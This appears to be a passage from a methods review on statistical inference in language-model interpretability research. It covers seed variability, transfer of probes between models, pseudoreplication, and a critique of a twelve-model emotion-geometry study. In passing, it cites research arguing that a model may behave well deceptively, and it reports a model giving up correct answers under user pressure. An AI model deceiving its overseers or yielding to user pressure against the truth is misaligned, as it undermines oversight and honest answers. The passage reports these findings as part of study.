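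*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for more modern text-predicting models. It added nine seeds to the original run at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for 50 runs in total. Accuracy was again stable, but models with different seeds often answered individual questions differently. On two multiple-choice science tests, Cohen's kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in training error and lower final accuracy. A study of one randomly chosen run at that size would therefore have had a one in five chance of using an outlier.

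They also conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. Their evidence is that probes decoded seven linguistic properties about equally well from every seed, and that these probes changed at a similar pace during training. They did not compute a similarity score between two seeds' representations, so we can't infer from this result what RSA or CKA values to expect.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token predictions differed among five of the seeds at each model size. Early in training, all models mostly reproduced word frequencies, and their predictions then diverged as they learned to use context. The larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions differed more for nouns, verbs and adjectives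 than for words such as "the", and for rare tokens they differed more at the end of training than at the start. A single seed is least representative for names and other content words, which many interpretability prompts depend on.

Similarly, only some internal mechanisms recur across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared five GPT-2 models trained from scratch and found neurons that respond to the same inputs in different models. Removing these neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), models trained from four seeds developed the same overall structure, but one step in its development occurred in only two of them.

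Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of a word, for example by attending to the clue "marinated" when processing "lamb". They reran their analysis of the 14-million-parameter Pythia on nine seeds. In all of them, attention to the clue rose most sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. A paper that studied one seed could report the layer correctly for that seed, but the result would not hold in about half of the other runs. Rivière and Trott describe the runs as identical apart from their starting weights, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, each seed also changed how the training text was shuffled and divided into batches. The difference in layer could therefore be due to the starting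 weights or to the changes in shuffling and batching.

### What changes with size and family

Rivière and Trott also repeated the full analysis on the 410-million-parameter model, which changed the description of the mechanism. When they put "sort of" between the clue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the small model's strongest head attended to "of" instead of "friendly", which showed that it had mainly been attending to the previous word. Several heads in the larger model still attended to the clue, and some did so whether the clue was a noun or a verb. A study of the small model alone would have suggested that such heads depend heavily on word order.

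Evidence from several model families is often harder to interpret. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52 to 82% similar across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and says that calling them universal would require much broader evidence. These figures would be easier to interpret if the paper also gave the similarity between training runs of one model with different seeds. If that were also about 80%, the circuits in the most similar families would differ no more than those in two runs of the same model.

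Replication can be quick for small models. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran the same circuit search on models from six families, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run took between 86 and 366 seconds, so running every model on two tasks and three resamples of the data would take less than four hours. Trott considers the objection that generalisation will become unnecessary because automated methods will let researchers analyse every model. Analysing every model is a good solution when the weights are available, but it doesn't help with closed models or models that don't exist yet. Trott adds that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the differences they found.

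### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the result of an analysis could be transferred between models, rather than repeating the analysis in each one. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tried all 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they built a tool in a source model, transferred it to a target model with a linear map, and compared it with the same kind of tool built in the target. They fitted the map using only the two models' representations of the same unlabelled prompts.

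Two of the tools read information from a model:

- The *correctness direction* is the representation of a question with its correct answer, minus the average for its incorrect answers, averaged over 50 questions. It picks the candidate answer that lies furthest along this direction. The tests were ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.
- The *sentiment probe* is the average representation of 50 positive film reviews minus that of 50 negative ones. It classifies new reviews by which side of the midpoint they fall on.

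For correctness, they report the share of the target's own gain that the carried tool reproduces:

recovery = (carried − baseline)/(own − baseline).

For example, Qwen2.5-7B gets 52% of the ARC questions right when scored on its most probable answer, and 78% when scored with its own correctness direction. A carried direction that reached 75% would recover 23 of the 26 points between those scores, or 88%. Sentiment results are reported as plain accuracy, which was 89.5% for the targets' own probes.

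| Data used to fit the map | Recovery, ARC | Recovery, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

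Negative values mean the tool did worse than the baseline. A third tool, which affects whether a model refuses requests, depended on the map's data in a similar way.

The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. The reason seems to be that the map had seen questions alone, while the correctness direction reads a question followed by a candidate answer. Armstrong and colleagues measure this problem with a *coverage score*. Let aᵢ be the tool's component along the i-th principal direction of the map's training data, sᵢ the amount of variation in the data along that direction, and λ the penalty that keeps the map's weights small. Then

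c² = Σᵢ [aᵢsᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)]² / Σᵢ aᵢ².

Suppose a tool has components 3 and 4, and λ is 1. If the data have variation 99 along the first direction and none along the second, coverage is c = 3 × 0.99/5 = 0.59, and the map loses the larger component. Adding prompts that bring the variation along the second direction to 9 raises c to 0.93. In the experiments, prompts from the task raised average coverage for ARC from 0.58 to 0.83. Across all pairs and maps, coverage had a rank correlation with recovery of 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment.

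A failed transfer is weak evidence that two models differ. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, recovery on ARC averaged 45% within model families and 11% across them, which suggested a difference between families. When the map was also fitted on prompts from the task, the averages were 85% and 88%.

The successful transfers are good evidence that a finding from one model can apply to others, though the intervals for ARC are wide because its 90 usable pairs are drawn from only 11 models. Random directions failed, so not just any direction would produce the result. But these controls don't rule out a simpler property that correct answers share, such as more natural wording. Averaged word vectors would have been a harder test. The researchers also never used the correctness and sentiment tools to change a model's behaviour, so the results show that the target model contains the information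 in a corresponding form but don't show that it uses it.

Recovery is meaningful only if the target's own tool works, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded targets where it didn't. On ARC, this excluded the two smallest models, where the correctness direction failed to beat the baseline by five points. The original finding therefore replicated in nine of eleven models, and the 88% describes only those nine. The researchers had to run every target model to fit the map and then test the tool, so their results don't justify skipping that step for a twelfth model.

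### When one model is enough

Some claims do not need a second model, most clearly those made in an audit of one deployed system. A company that wants to know whether its model represents a request as harmful needs to test that model on more prompts, and an average over other models would not help. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based only on behaviour are not robust to problems such as a model that behaves well deceptively, which is a reason to examine the internals of particular systems. Trott also accepts that generalisation is no concern for purely idiographic work, which aims only to understand a particular case.

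An audit of a single model supports a claim only about the version audited, on prompts like those tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) constructed 32 variants of four tasks and tested circuits from three models on 136 pairs of variants. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another variant of the same task in the same model. An auditor therefore needs prompts that cover how people use the system, and has to repeat the audit after the model is retrained.

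One model can also show that something is possible. If a language model trained only on text has a certain internal structure, then text alone can produce that structure, though it may not usually do so. Likewise, if the key head is in different layers in two seeds, the claim that it is always in layer 3 is false. These conclusions depend on the single case being real, so tests against chance and comparisons with simpler explanations matter more than usual.

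The third case is a large causal effect. If removing one component eliminates a behaviour on nearly every prompt, and removing similar components has no effect, a few dozen prompts may be enough to show that the component matters in that model. A formal significance test would add little. But an effect that is large in one model may be small in another. When Rivière and Trott disabled the heads that attended to the clue, performance fell about 30 times more in the 14-million-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter one. In the larger model's best layer, disabling these heads did no more damage than disabling control heads. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so other heads may do the same job.

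## How many independent models does a study really have?

A study of several models can have far fewer independent models than data points, because models often share origins and the study may measure each one many times. Counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is called *pseudoreplication*. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) compares it to a reading experiment. A participant who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations but is still one participant, and the same is true of a model that answers 40 prompts.

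The right unit of analysis is the prompt for a claim about how one model treats a certain kind of prompt, and the model for a claim about language models in general.

### Ten pairs from five models

Similarity scores are easy to mistake for independent observations because each score compares two models. Five models form ten pairs, but each model is in four of them. If one model has unusual representations, four of the ten scores will be low for the same reason.

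To see how much this matters, write the score of models i and j as

xᵢⱼ = μ + gᵢ + gⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, gᵢ is model i's tendency to score high or low with every partner, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. In the average over all pairs of M models, each g has a weight of 2/M. The variance of the average is therefore

4σ_g²/M + σ_e²/(number of pairs).

Only the second term shrinks with the number of pairs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, give this formula for a study of 38 models, in which each model is in 37 of the 703 pairs. They attribute 58.6% of the variance in the ranks of their main measure to differences between models. If the same share applied to a similarity score, the pairs would be worth far fewer independent ones:

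| Models | Pairs | Equivalent number of independent pairs | Factor by which a naive standard error is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 91 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 38 | 703 | 32 | 4.7 |

The mistake gets worse as a study grows, because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of models.

### How closely related are the models?

The number of models in a study can overstate how many are independent. A base model and its chat version are near-copies, since developers make the chat version by training the base model a little further. Some relationships are less obvious, and researchers have looked for them in models' weights, outputs, representations and mistakes.

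Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare models' weights to test whether the models are independent. Their null hypothesis is that two models started training from separate random weights. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so training could equally well have produced the same model with its units shuffled. In its basic form, the test is a permutation test on units instead of items. It shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test found all 69 related pairs, including those with a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

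A second version of the test, which also works across architectures, traced the layers of Llama 3.2-1B and 3B to particular layers of Llama 3.1-8B. Because the 1B model inherited weights from the 8B model, comparing the two changes the size but not the seed. Models that pass the test may still be related in other ways, since Zhu and colleagues count models as independent if their starting weights were separate, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

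Outputs can reveal some of these other connections. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics to build family trees of 111 open and 45 closed models. They compared each prompt to a gene, and the different ways of continuing it, cut off after four characters, to the variants of that gene. With 32 continuations of each of 128 prompts, they estimated the probability P(a|g) of each continuation a after prompt g, and calculated the similarity of two models as

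S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The distance is −log S. Suppose there is one prompt, which model 1 continues with "blue" 80% of the time and "grey" 20% of the time, while model 2 does so 60% and 40% of the time. Then S is 0.94 and the distance is 0.06.

For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the resulting tree had the same shape as their known history. In the larger tree, most Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although three different organisations made them. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. A study of these three models would therefore include three developers, but the models' training text would overlap substantially.

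Relatedness also affects the scores these studies report. Armstrong and colleagues computed RSA for 136 pairs of models and found an average of 0.71 within families and 0.53 across them. If a researcher compared three Llama models and two Qwen models, four of the ten pairs would be within a family, so the average RSA would be about 0.60. Reporting that average as typical of any two language models would overstate the similarity between families.

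### Shared mistakes

Two good models will agree on many correct answers whatever their origins, so their mistakes are useful evidence of how independent they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8, but pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often.

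Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A researcher who relied on developers' names would have counted them as independent.

High agreement between models doesn't always mean they share an origin, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Agreement is even weaker evidence of a shared origin in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping web text and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who picked their probabilities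 independently and uniformly at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

Tieman and Markou's baseline is better. For each pair, they estimated how strongly the wrong answers attract models in general from the other 36 models, and counted only agreement beyond that. They then tested whether the style of a model's ordinary answers predicts which models it will fail with. To measure style, they collected about 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers of two models together. If C is the compressed length, the distance between answers x and y is

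[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two answers that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. The researchers then subtracted the distance expected from the answers' length and mix of characters, which they estimated by shuffling the bytes within each answer.

Pairs of models with a greater remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, the average partial rank correlation was −0.22 (interval −0.31 to −0.12). It weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with two stronger measures of meaning. The interval around −0.22 treats the ten benchmarks as the units, but all ten results come from the same 38 models, so it describes what to expect from a new benchmark rather than from new models. When Tieman and Markou resampled models, the interval excluded zero on only four benchmarks.

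They conclude that counts of developers or families may overstate how diverse a set of models is. That is plausible, but no single scale of relatedness exists to replace those counts. They could also compute PhyloLM's distance for 30 models, where it had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with their own measure and did not predict shared errors. This may be partly because they had to use chat interfaces, which Yax and colleagues warn can distort the first characters of a reply.

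### An effective number of models

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for observations that come in groups. If m models come in families of k, and the results of two models from one family have a correlation of ρ, the average over the models is as precise as an average over

m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. Six models made up of three base models and their chat versions, with ρ = 0.9, are worth 3.2 independent models. With ρ = 0.2, they would be worth 5.

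The correlation ρ between models in the same family depends on the finding, so the same set of models can have a different effective number for each finding. A chat model may differ greatly from its base model in how it represents harmful requests but hardly at all in how it represents colours. Estimating ρ requires several families with at least two models each, which small studies rarely have. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1, which means counting each family as one model.

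### Resampling models instead of pairs

The bootstrap can allow for shared models if it draws whole models instead of pairs. Tieman and Markou did this as follows:

1. Draw 38 models from the original 38, with replacement.
2. Form all pairs of the drawn models, leaving out any pair that consists of a model and its own copy.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on these pairs, including the controls.
4. Do this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

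It is important to leave out copies for the same reason as when the bootstrap draws a prompt twice. The method gave a false positive in 3% of 300 simulations with no true association, below the nominal 5%.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated intervals both ways for the tools that they carried between models. With the map fitted only on ordinary questions, the results were:

| Tool | Average recovery | Interval from resampling pairs | Interval from resampling models |
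|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 47% to 59% | 37% to 70% |
| Correctness direction, ARC | 16% | 2% to 30% | −23% to 46% |
| Correctness direction, TruthfulQA | 77% | 73% to 80% | 69% to 85% |

The intervals from resampling models are two to three times as wide as those from resampling pairs. For ARC, resampling pairs suggests that the carried direction works a little better than no direction, but the intervals from resampling models are too wide to tell whether it does.

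Even the wider intervals treat the 11 models as independent, although nine of them are Llama, Qwen or Gemma models and Llama-3.2-1B inherited weights from Llama-3.1-8B. Resampling whole families would account for this dependence, but there are only five families.

With so few units, the bootstrap becomes unreliable. Suppose a researcher measures how well models match human similarity judgements, and the averages for three families are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. There are 27 ways to draw three families with replacement. One of them draws the lowest family three times, and another draws the highest three times. Each is 3.7% of the draws, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0.30 to 0.50, the full range of the data. An interval based on the t-distribution runs from 0.15 to 0.65. With five families and the same average and standard deviation,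 the t-based interval would run from 0.28 to 0.52.

### Models as random effects

A *random-effects model* treats each language model's deviation from the average as a draw from a distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution along with its other parameters. It can use every response without treating the responses as independent, and can separate several sources of variation.

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) divided the variance in seven language models' scores on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages into components. On tests of understanding, differences between the models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On tests of reasoning, the largest component, at 46.3%, was the interaction between model and benchmark, which means that a model's relative performance depended on the test. An average over the reasoning tests would hide this. In a study of representations,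 an interaction between model and prompt would mean that the prompts with strong effects in one model have weak effects in another.

Seven models are too few to estimate the spread between models well. If their effects were independent and roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. With 20 models, it would run from 0.76 to 1.5 times. This supports Lin's suggestion of about 20 or more models for this method. Uppadhyay and colleagues' seven models also come from only four developers. Their analysis is Bayesian, so prior assumptions keep the estimates within reasonable limits, but those assumptions influence the result more when there are so few models.

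Averaging is simpler and often sufficient. The researcher averages the observations for each model, or each family, into one number and analyses those numbers. According to Lin, this gives the same result as a random-effects model when every unit has the same number of observations, although it discards information about how responses vary within a model.

When a study has fewer than five independent models, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of the models tested. The researcher would list each model's score, with an interval that reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and make no claim about other models. Statistical tests are still useful. For example, if two models answer the same prompts, the researcher can compare their scores prompt by prompt to test whether one does better on prompts of this kind.

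### What five out of five can establish

The lower limit for repeated training runs, 0.05 to the power 1/k, also applies to k independent families that all show an effect. If five out of five show it, the 95% lower bound on the share of families that would show it is about 0.55. For three out of three, the bound is 0.37. A single failure among five families lowers the bound from 0.55 to 0.34. Reaching a bound of 0.8 would take 14 families without a failure.

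Five is also the smallest number of families for which agreement in direction is significant by itself. If each family were equally likely to show a positive or a negative effect, all five would be positive with probability 1/32, or 0.03. For four families, the probability is 1/16, or 0.06.

These calculations count families, so five models from two families give a bound of only 0.22 if members of a family always behave alike. The calculations also assume that the families are a random sample from the population in question, but researchers usually choose well-known models with public weights.

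Resampling also can't detect the effect of text that all the families share, such as Common Crawl. This effect doesn't undermine a claim about current language models, because they all learn from web text. But it weakens a claim that any system that learns language must develop the same structure, because five families shaped by the same text would provide little more evidence than one.

### More models or more prompts?

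The earlier formula for the standard error had one term for models and one for prompts. To include effects that an item has only in one model, suppose that every model in a study sees the same items, and write the result for model j on item i as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + bᵢ + cᵢⱼ.

Here aⱼ is the model's general deviation from the average, bᵢ is the item's, and cᵢⱼ is the part that belongs to that combination of model and item. Let their standard deviations be σ_M, σ_I and σ_MI. Averaging over m models and n items leaves m different values of a, n of b and mn of c. If all of these are independent, the variance of the average is

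σ²_M/m + σ²_I/n + σ²_MI/(mn).

Adding models does not reduce the second term, just as adding items does not reduce the first. With σ_M = 0.1 and the other two at 0.5, one model on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.10. Testing five models on the same 200 items also takes 1,000 runs but gives a standard error of 0.06. An item bootstrap on the single model would again leave out the differences between models and give about 0.02.

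| Models | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.11 |

Testing fifty models on 20 items gives a slightly less precise estimate than testing one model on 1,000 items, because all fifty models share the same few items. For a total of N runs, the best number of models is (σ_M/σ_I)√N, where σ_M and σ_I are the standard deviations across models and across items. Here that is about six models.

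In a small study, the first few additional models usually help most. With the same standard deviations, one model on 30 prompts has a standard error of 0.16. Adding four models lowers it to 0.11 with 150 runs, almost as low as one model on 1,000 prompts. With five models on 30 prompts, doubling the prompts lowers the standard error to 0.08, while doubling the models lowers it only to 0.10. New prompts also usually take less work to add than new models, which the researcher has to download and set up.

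The formula is exact for results that are averages over items, such as accuracy, but only a rough guide for RSA and CKA, which depend on relations between items. For related models, the effective number of models should replace m in the first term. If the five models on 200 items all came from one family with ρ = 0.7, they would count as 1.3 models, and the standard error would be 0.095 instead of 0.06, only slightly smaller than with a single model.

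## How do these tests change the reading of one small study?

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) asked whether different language models arrange emotions in the same way. Anthropic had earlier found directions for 171 emotions in one large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jeong looked for 21 categories (20 emotions plus "neutral") in twelve open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These were the base and instruction-trained ("instruct") versions of Gemma-3 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong counts them as six families, although both Llamas come from Meta.

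Jeong gave all twelve models the same short passages about people feeling each emotion. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the last-token activations over its passages, then subtracted the average of all 21 categories. The cosines between the 210 pairs of resulting vectors form each model's RDM.

| Models compared | RSA |
|---|---|
| Base and instruct versions of one model, without Gemma-3 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
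| Ten pairs of instruct models, without Gemma-3 | 0.74 to 0.92 (average 0.83) |
| Gemma-3 instruct and the other five instruct models | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| Gemma-3 base and all eleven other models | 0.17 to 0.25 |

### A p-value for 210 dependent distances

Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 have an RSA score of 0.81. In the text, Jeong rightly declines to give a p-value for this score because the 210 distances are not independent. But the title of a figure about the same two models includes p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹, which is roughly what standard software returns when it treats the distances as independent. Jeong also compares the score with a "null distribution" made up of the other model pairs. Those pairs may be similar for the same reason as this one, so they don't form a null distribution.

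A Mantel test would shuffle the 21 emotions instead. The variance formula for RSA gives the shuffled scores a standard deviation of 0.07 if no emotion stands out, and 0.12 if half of the variance comes from emotions that do, so a score of 0.81 is 7 to 11 standard deviations above zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the test would almost certainly give p = 0.0001, the lowest value possible, for this pair and the nine others, so luck doesn't explain the main result.

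The test would be more informative for Gemma-3 base. Jeong treats its scores of around 0.2 as noise, partly because they are nearly the same with every other model. But most of the other models have similar RDMs, so even a random RDM would get about the same score with nearly all of them. Gemma-3 base's average score of 0.21 is 1.8 to 2.9 standard deviations above zero, which suggests that it may weakly share the common arrangement.

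### Shared emotions or shared passages?

Much of the similarity could come from a single contrast. Eight of the emotions are clearly positive and eleven clearly negative. Suppose two models place every pair of the same kind closer together than every mixed pair, but agree on nothing else. Of the 171 pairs among these 19 emotions, 83 are of the same kind and 88 are mixed, and the average RSA would be about

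3 × (83/171) × (88/171) = 0.75.

The lowest of the ten scores is 0.74. Real models probably don't separate positive from negative emotions cleanly enough for that contrast alone to give a score of 0.75. A permutation test that shuffles the positive and negative emotions separately would show whether the models also agree on finer distinctions.

The passages are a harder problem. If the passages for "happy" and "grateful" both describe a family dinner, every model may place the two emotions close together because of the dinner. Shuffling the emotions doesn't test this explanation, and neither does any other null hypothesis in the study. There are also very few passages. Jeong mentions several per emotion in one place and 21 in total in another. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, a companion study (Jeong, 2026), used three per emotion. An automatic classifier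 recognised the intended emotion in 14 of 15 passages about basic emotions but in only 13 of 45 about subtler ones. Jeong attributes the lower rate to the classifier's seven categories. That explanation is plausible, but it means the subtler passages remain unchecked.

The most direct test would use different passages, on different topics, for the two models in a pair. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports such a test on six Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, on the same 100 topics. Hollowell fitted a linear map between two models on four fifths of the emotions, then checked whether the map placed each remaining emotion nearest its own vector in the second model. It did so for at least half of the emotions in every pair of models, even when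 the two models' stories were on different topics.

But simple word counts, with no language model and no map, did as well. They matched about 88% of the emotions across the two sets of topics, and removing the names of the emotions made no difference. So different topics would rule out the family dinner as an explanation, but not the vocabulary people use for each emotion. Hollowell also built emotion vectors by averaging the models' token embeddings. These correlated at about 0.5 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for vectors from two thirds of the way through the models. Jeong's scores therefore need to be compared with the RSA between a model and word counts or averaged word vectors for the same passages.

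The source of the text can matter too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two models using stories written by each of them. It reports correlations of up to 0.45 with human ratings of arousal (how activated an emotion makes people feel) for stories by one model, but below 0.21 for stories by the other. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) changes the source of the material within one model before comparing models with different architectures, which is a sensible order for such comparisons.

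### Does choosing the best layer inflate the scores?

Jeong chose one layer for each model, which might seem to call for a max-statistic correction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) needed one because it used 45 pairs of true and false statements to pick the layer of a small Qwen model where a single direction best separated true from false. The best layer had an average AUC of 0.59 with shuffled labels and 0.94 with the real ones.

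Jeong's choice of layer doesn't need that correction, because it didn't depend on the similarity between models. Jeong chose the layer with the lowest average cosine between a model's own 21 vectors. Shuffling the emotion names doesn't change that average, so every shuffle would give the same layer.

The criterion has a different flaw. After the subtraction of the overall average, the 21 vectors add up to zero. If uᵢ is vector i rescaled to length 1, then

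average cosine = (|Σᵢ uᵢ|² − 21)/420.

This value can't fall below −0.05, and it equals −0.05 whenever the original vectors are equally long, however the emotions are arranged. The search, as Jeong describes it, therefore favours layers where the vectors have similar lengths rather than layers where the emotions are furthest apart.

It is hard to know how much the choice of layer matters. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found that the overall arrangement in Gemma 2 27B was stable across a broad band of layers. Other results depend more on the layer. In the six-model study, the match with arousal ratings was 0.168 higher in the 27-billion-parameter base model than in the 2-billion one. When Hollowell read the smaller model one layer later, the difference shrank to 0.012.

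### Is Gemma-3 really different?

Jeong leaves Gemma-3 out of the claim that emotion geometry is universal, mainly because of the model's anisotropy. In the base model, neutral sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Jeong argues that cosine-based comparisons become unreliable above about 0.95, and correctly points out that shifting and rescaling an RDM can't help, because neither changes a correlation.

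High anisotropy is a reason for caution but isn't conclusive. Jeong measured it before subtracting the average, a step that removes the shared direction. The instruct version of Gemma-3 has an anisotropy of 0.982 and still scores 0.53 to 0.63 with the other models, well above chance. A few coordinates with very large variance could still distort the RDM. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three coordinates often dominate similarity measures in language models, and that standardising each coordinate corrects for them. Standardising Gemma-3's coordinates would be an easy check.

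Numerical errors may also have affected the result. Jeong ran every model in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models, warns in *Gemma 3* (2025) that the activations of Gemma-3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters can become infinite in this format. In Jeong's data, the cosines for Gemma-3 base are undefined from about layer 12 onwards. Jeong's search for the best layer therefore covered only the first half of that model and selected layer 9, compared with layer 15 in the instruct version.

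This weakens another of Jeong's conclusions, that instruction training reorganises immature representations but not mature ones. The Gemma-3 comparison is between different layers, and layer 15 could not have been selected for the base model. Jeong acknowledges the numerical problem, recommends repeating the extraction in another format, and calls the conclusion a hypothesis based on one case.

The reason for excluding Gemma-3 also needs to be independent of the result. One figure labels an RSA of 0.7 as the "inclusion threshold" for the main group. If Jeong had used that rule, the finding that all included pairs exceed 0.7 would be circular. The anisotropy rule avoids this circularity, but Jeong doesn't report fixing it in advance. With Gemma-3 included, the average over all 15 pairs of instruct models is 0.75 instead of 0.83. Models from four of five developers then show the strong similarity,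 which is compatible with a true share of developers as low as 34%.

### Twelve models, six sizes

Jeong reports that larger models are less anisotropic and have less varied RDMs, with correlations of around −0.88 over the twelve models. But the twelve are six models in two versions each, and both versions of a model have the same size and nearly the same representations. Averaging the two versions leaves six data points, which can be ordered in 720 ways.

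| Trend | Twelve models | Six averages, exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Width and anisotropy | −0.88 (p = 0.0001) | −0.90 (p = 0.03) |
| Parameters and anisotropy | −0.82 (p = 0.001) | −0.83 (p = 0.06) |
| Parameters and spread of the RDM | −0.89 (p = 0.0001) | −0.94 (p = 0.02) |
| Parameters and relative depth of the best layer | −0.48 (p = 0.11) | −0.77 (p = 0.10) |

The correlations are as strong as before, but the evidence for them is much weaker. None of the four has a p-value below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0125. Jeong concludes that size affects how sharply a model represents emotions, but not where in the network it does so. The data don't support that distinction, because there are only six data points and the correlation for depth (−0.77) is almost the same as the one for parameters and anisotropy (−0.83).

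The trend in the spread also needs a different interpretation. Jeong describes a large spread of cosines as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well, and concludes that larger models distinguish them better. But the spread falls with size, from 0.333 in Gemma-3 base to 0.093 in Mistral instruct. A smaller spread means the emotions are more nearly equidistant. If the average cosine is close to its minimum, a spread of 0.333 corresponds to about 6 effective dimensions, and a spread of 0.10 to about 17 out of a possible 20. Hollowell found a change in the same direction in Gemma 2, where effective dimensions rose from 6.9 in the smallest base model to 8.4 in the largest. Random differences between a few passages would also make the vectors more equidistant, so Jeong's figures may partly reflect noise.

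### Conclusions from a single pair

The two Llama instruct models have an RSA of 0.92, the highest of any two differently sized models. Jeong takes this as evidence that a family keeps its emotion geometry across sizes. But according to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 3-billion-parameter model by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then training what remained to imitate the outputs of two larger Llama 3.1 models. The 3-billion-parameter model may simply have inherited its similarity to Llama 3.1 8B.

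Training a model to imitate a larger one doesn't always produce the closest match. Vicidomini compared how 14 models arrange the directions that separate true from false statements in different categories, and predicted in advance that models trained this way would agree most, but two models trained from scratch ranked above both families of them. Testing whether family matters for emotions would require several families, each with at least two independently trained sizes.

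Jeong draws another broad conclusion from comparing Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Under repeated pressure from a user, the Qwen model gave up a correct answer in eight of ten scenarios, and the Llama model in two. Because their RSA is 0.81, Jeong concludes that such behavioural differences arise outside the emotion representation. But an RSA of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance in the ranked distances unshared, and the behavioural difference could be related to that part. A proper test would need more than one pair of models. It would measure whether models that behave more differently also have less similar RDMs, and would shuffle whole models to get a p-value.

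### What the second model revealed

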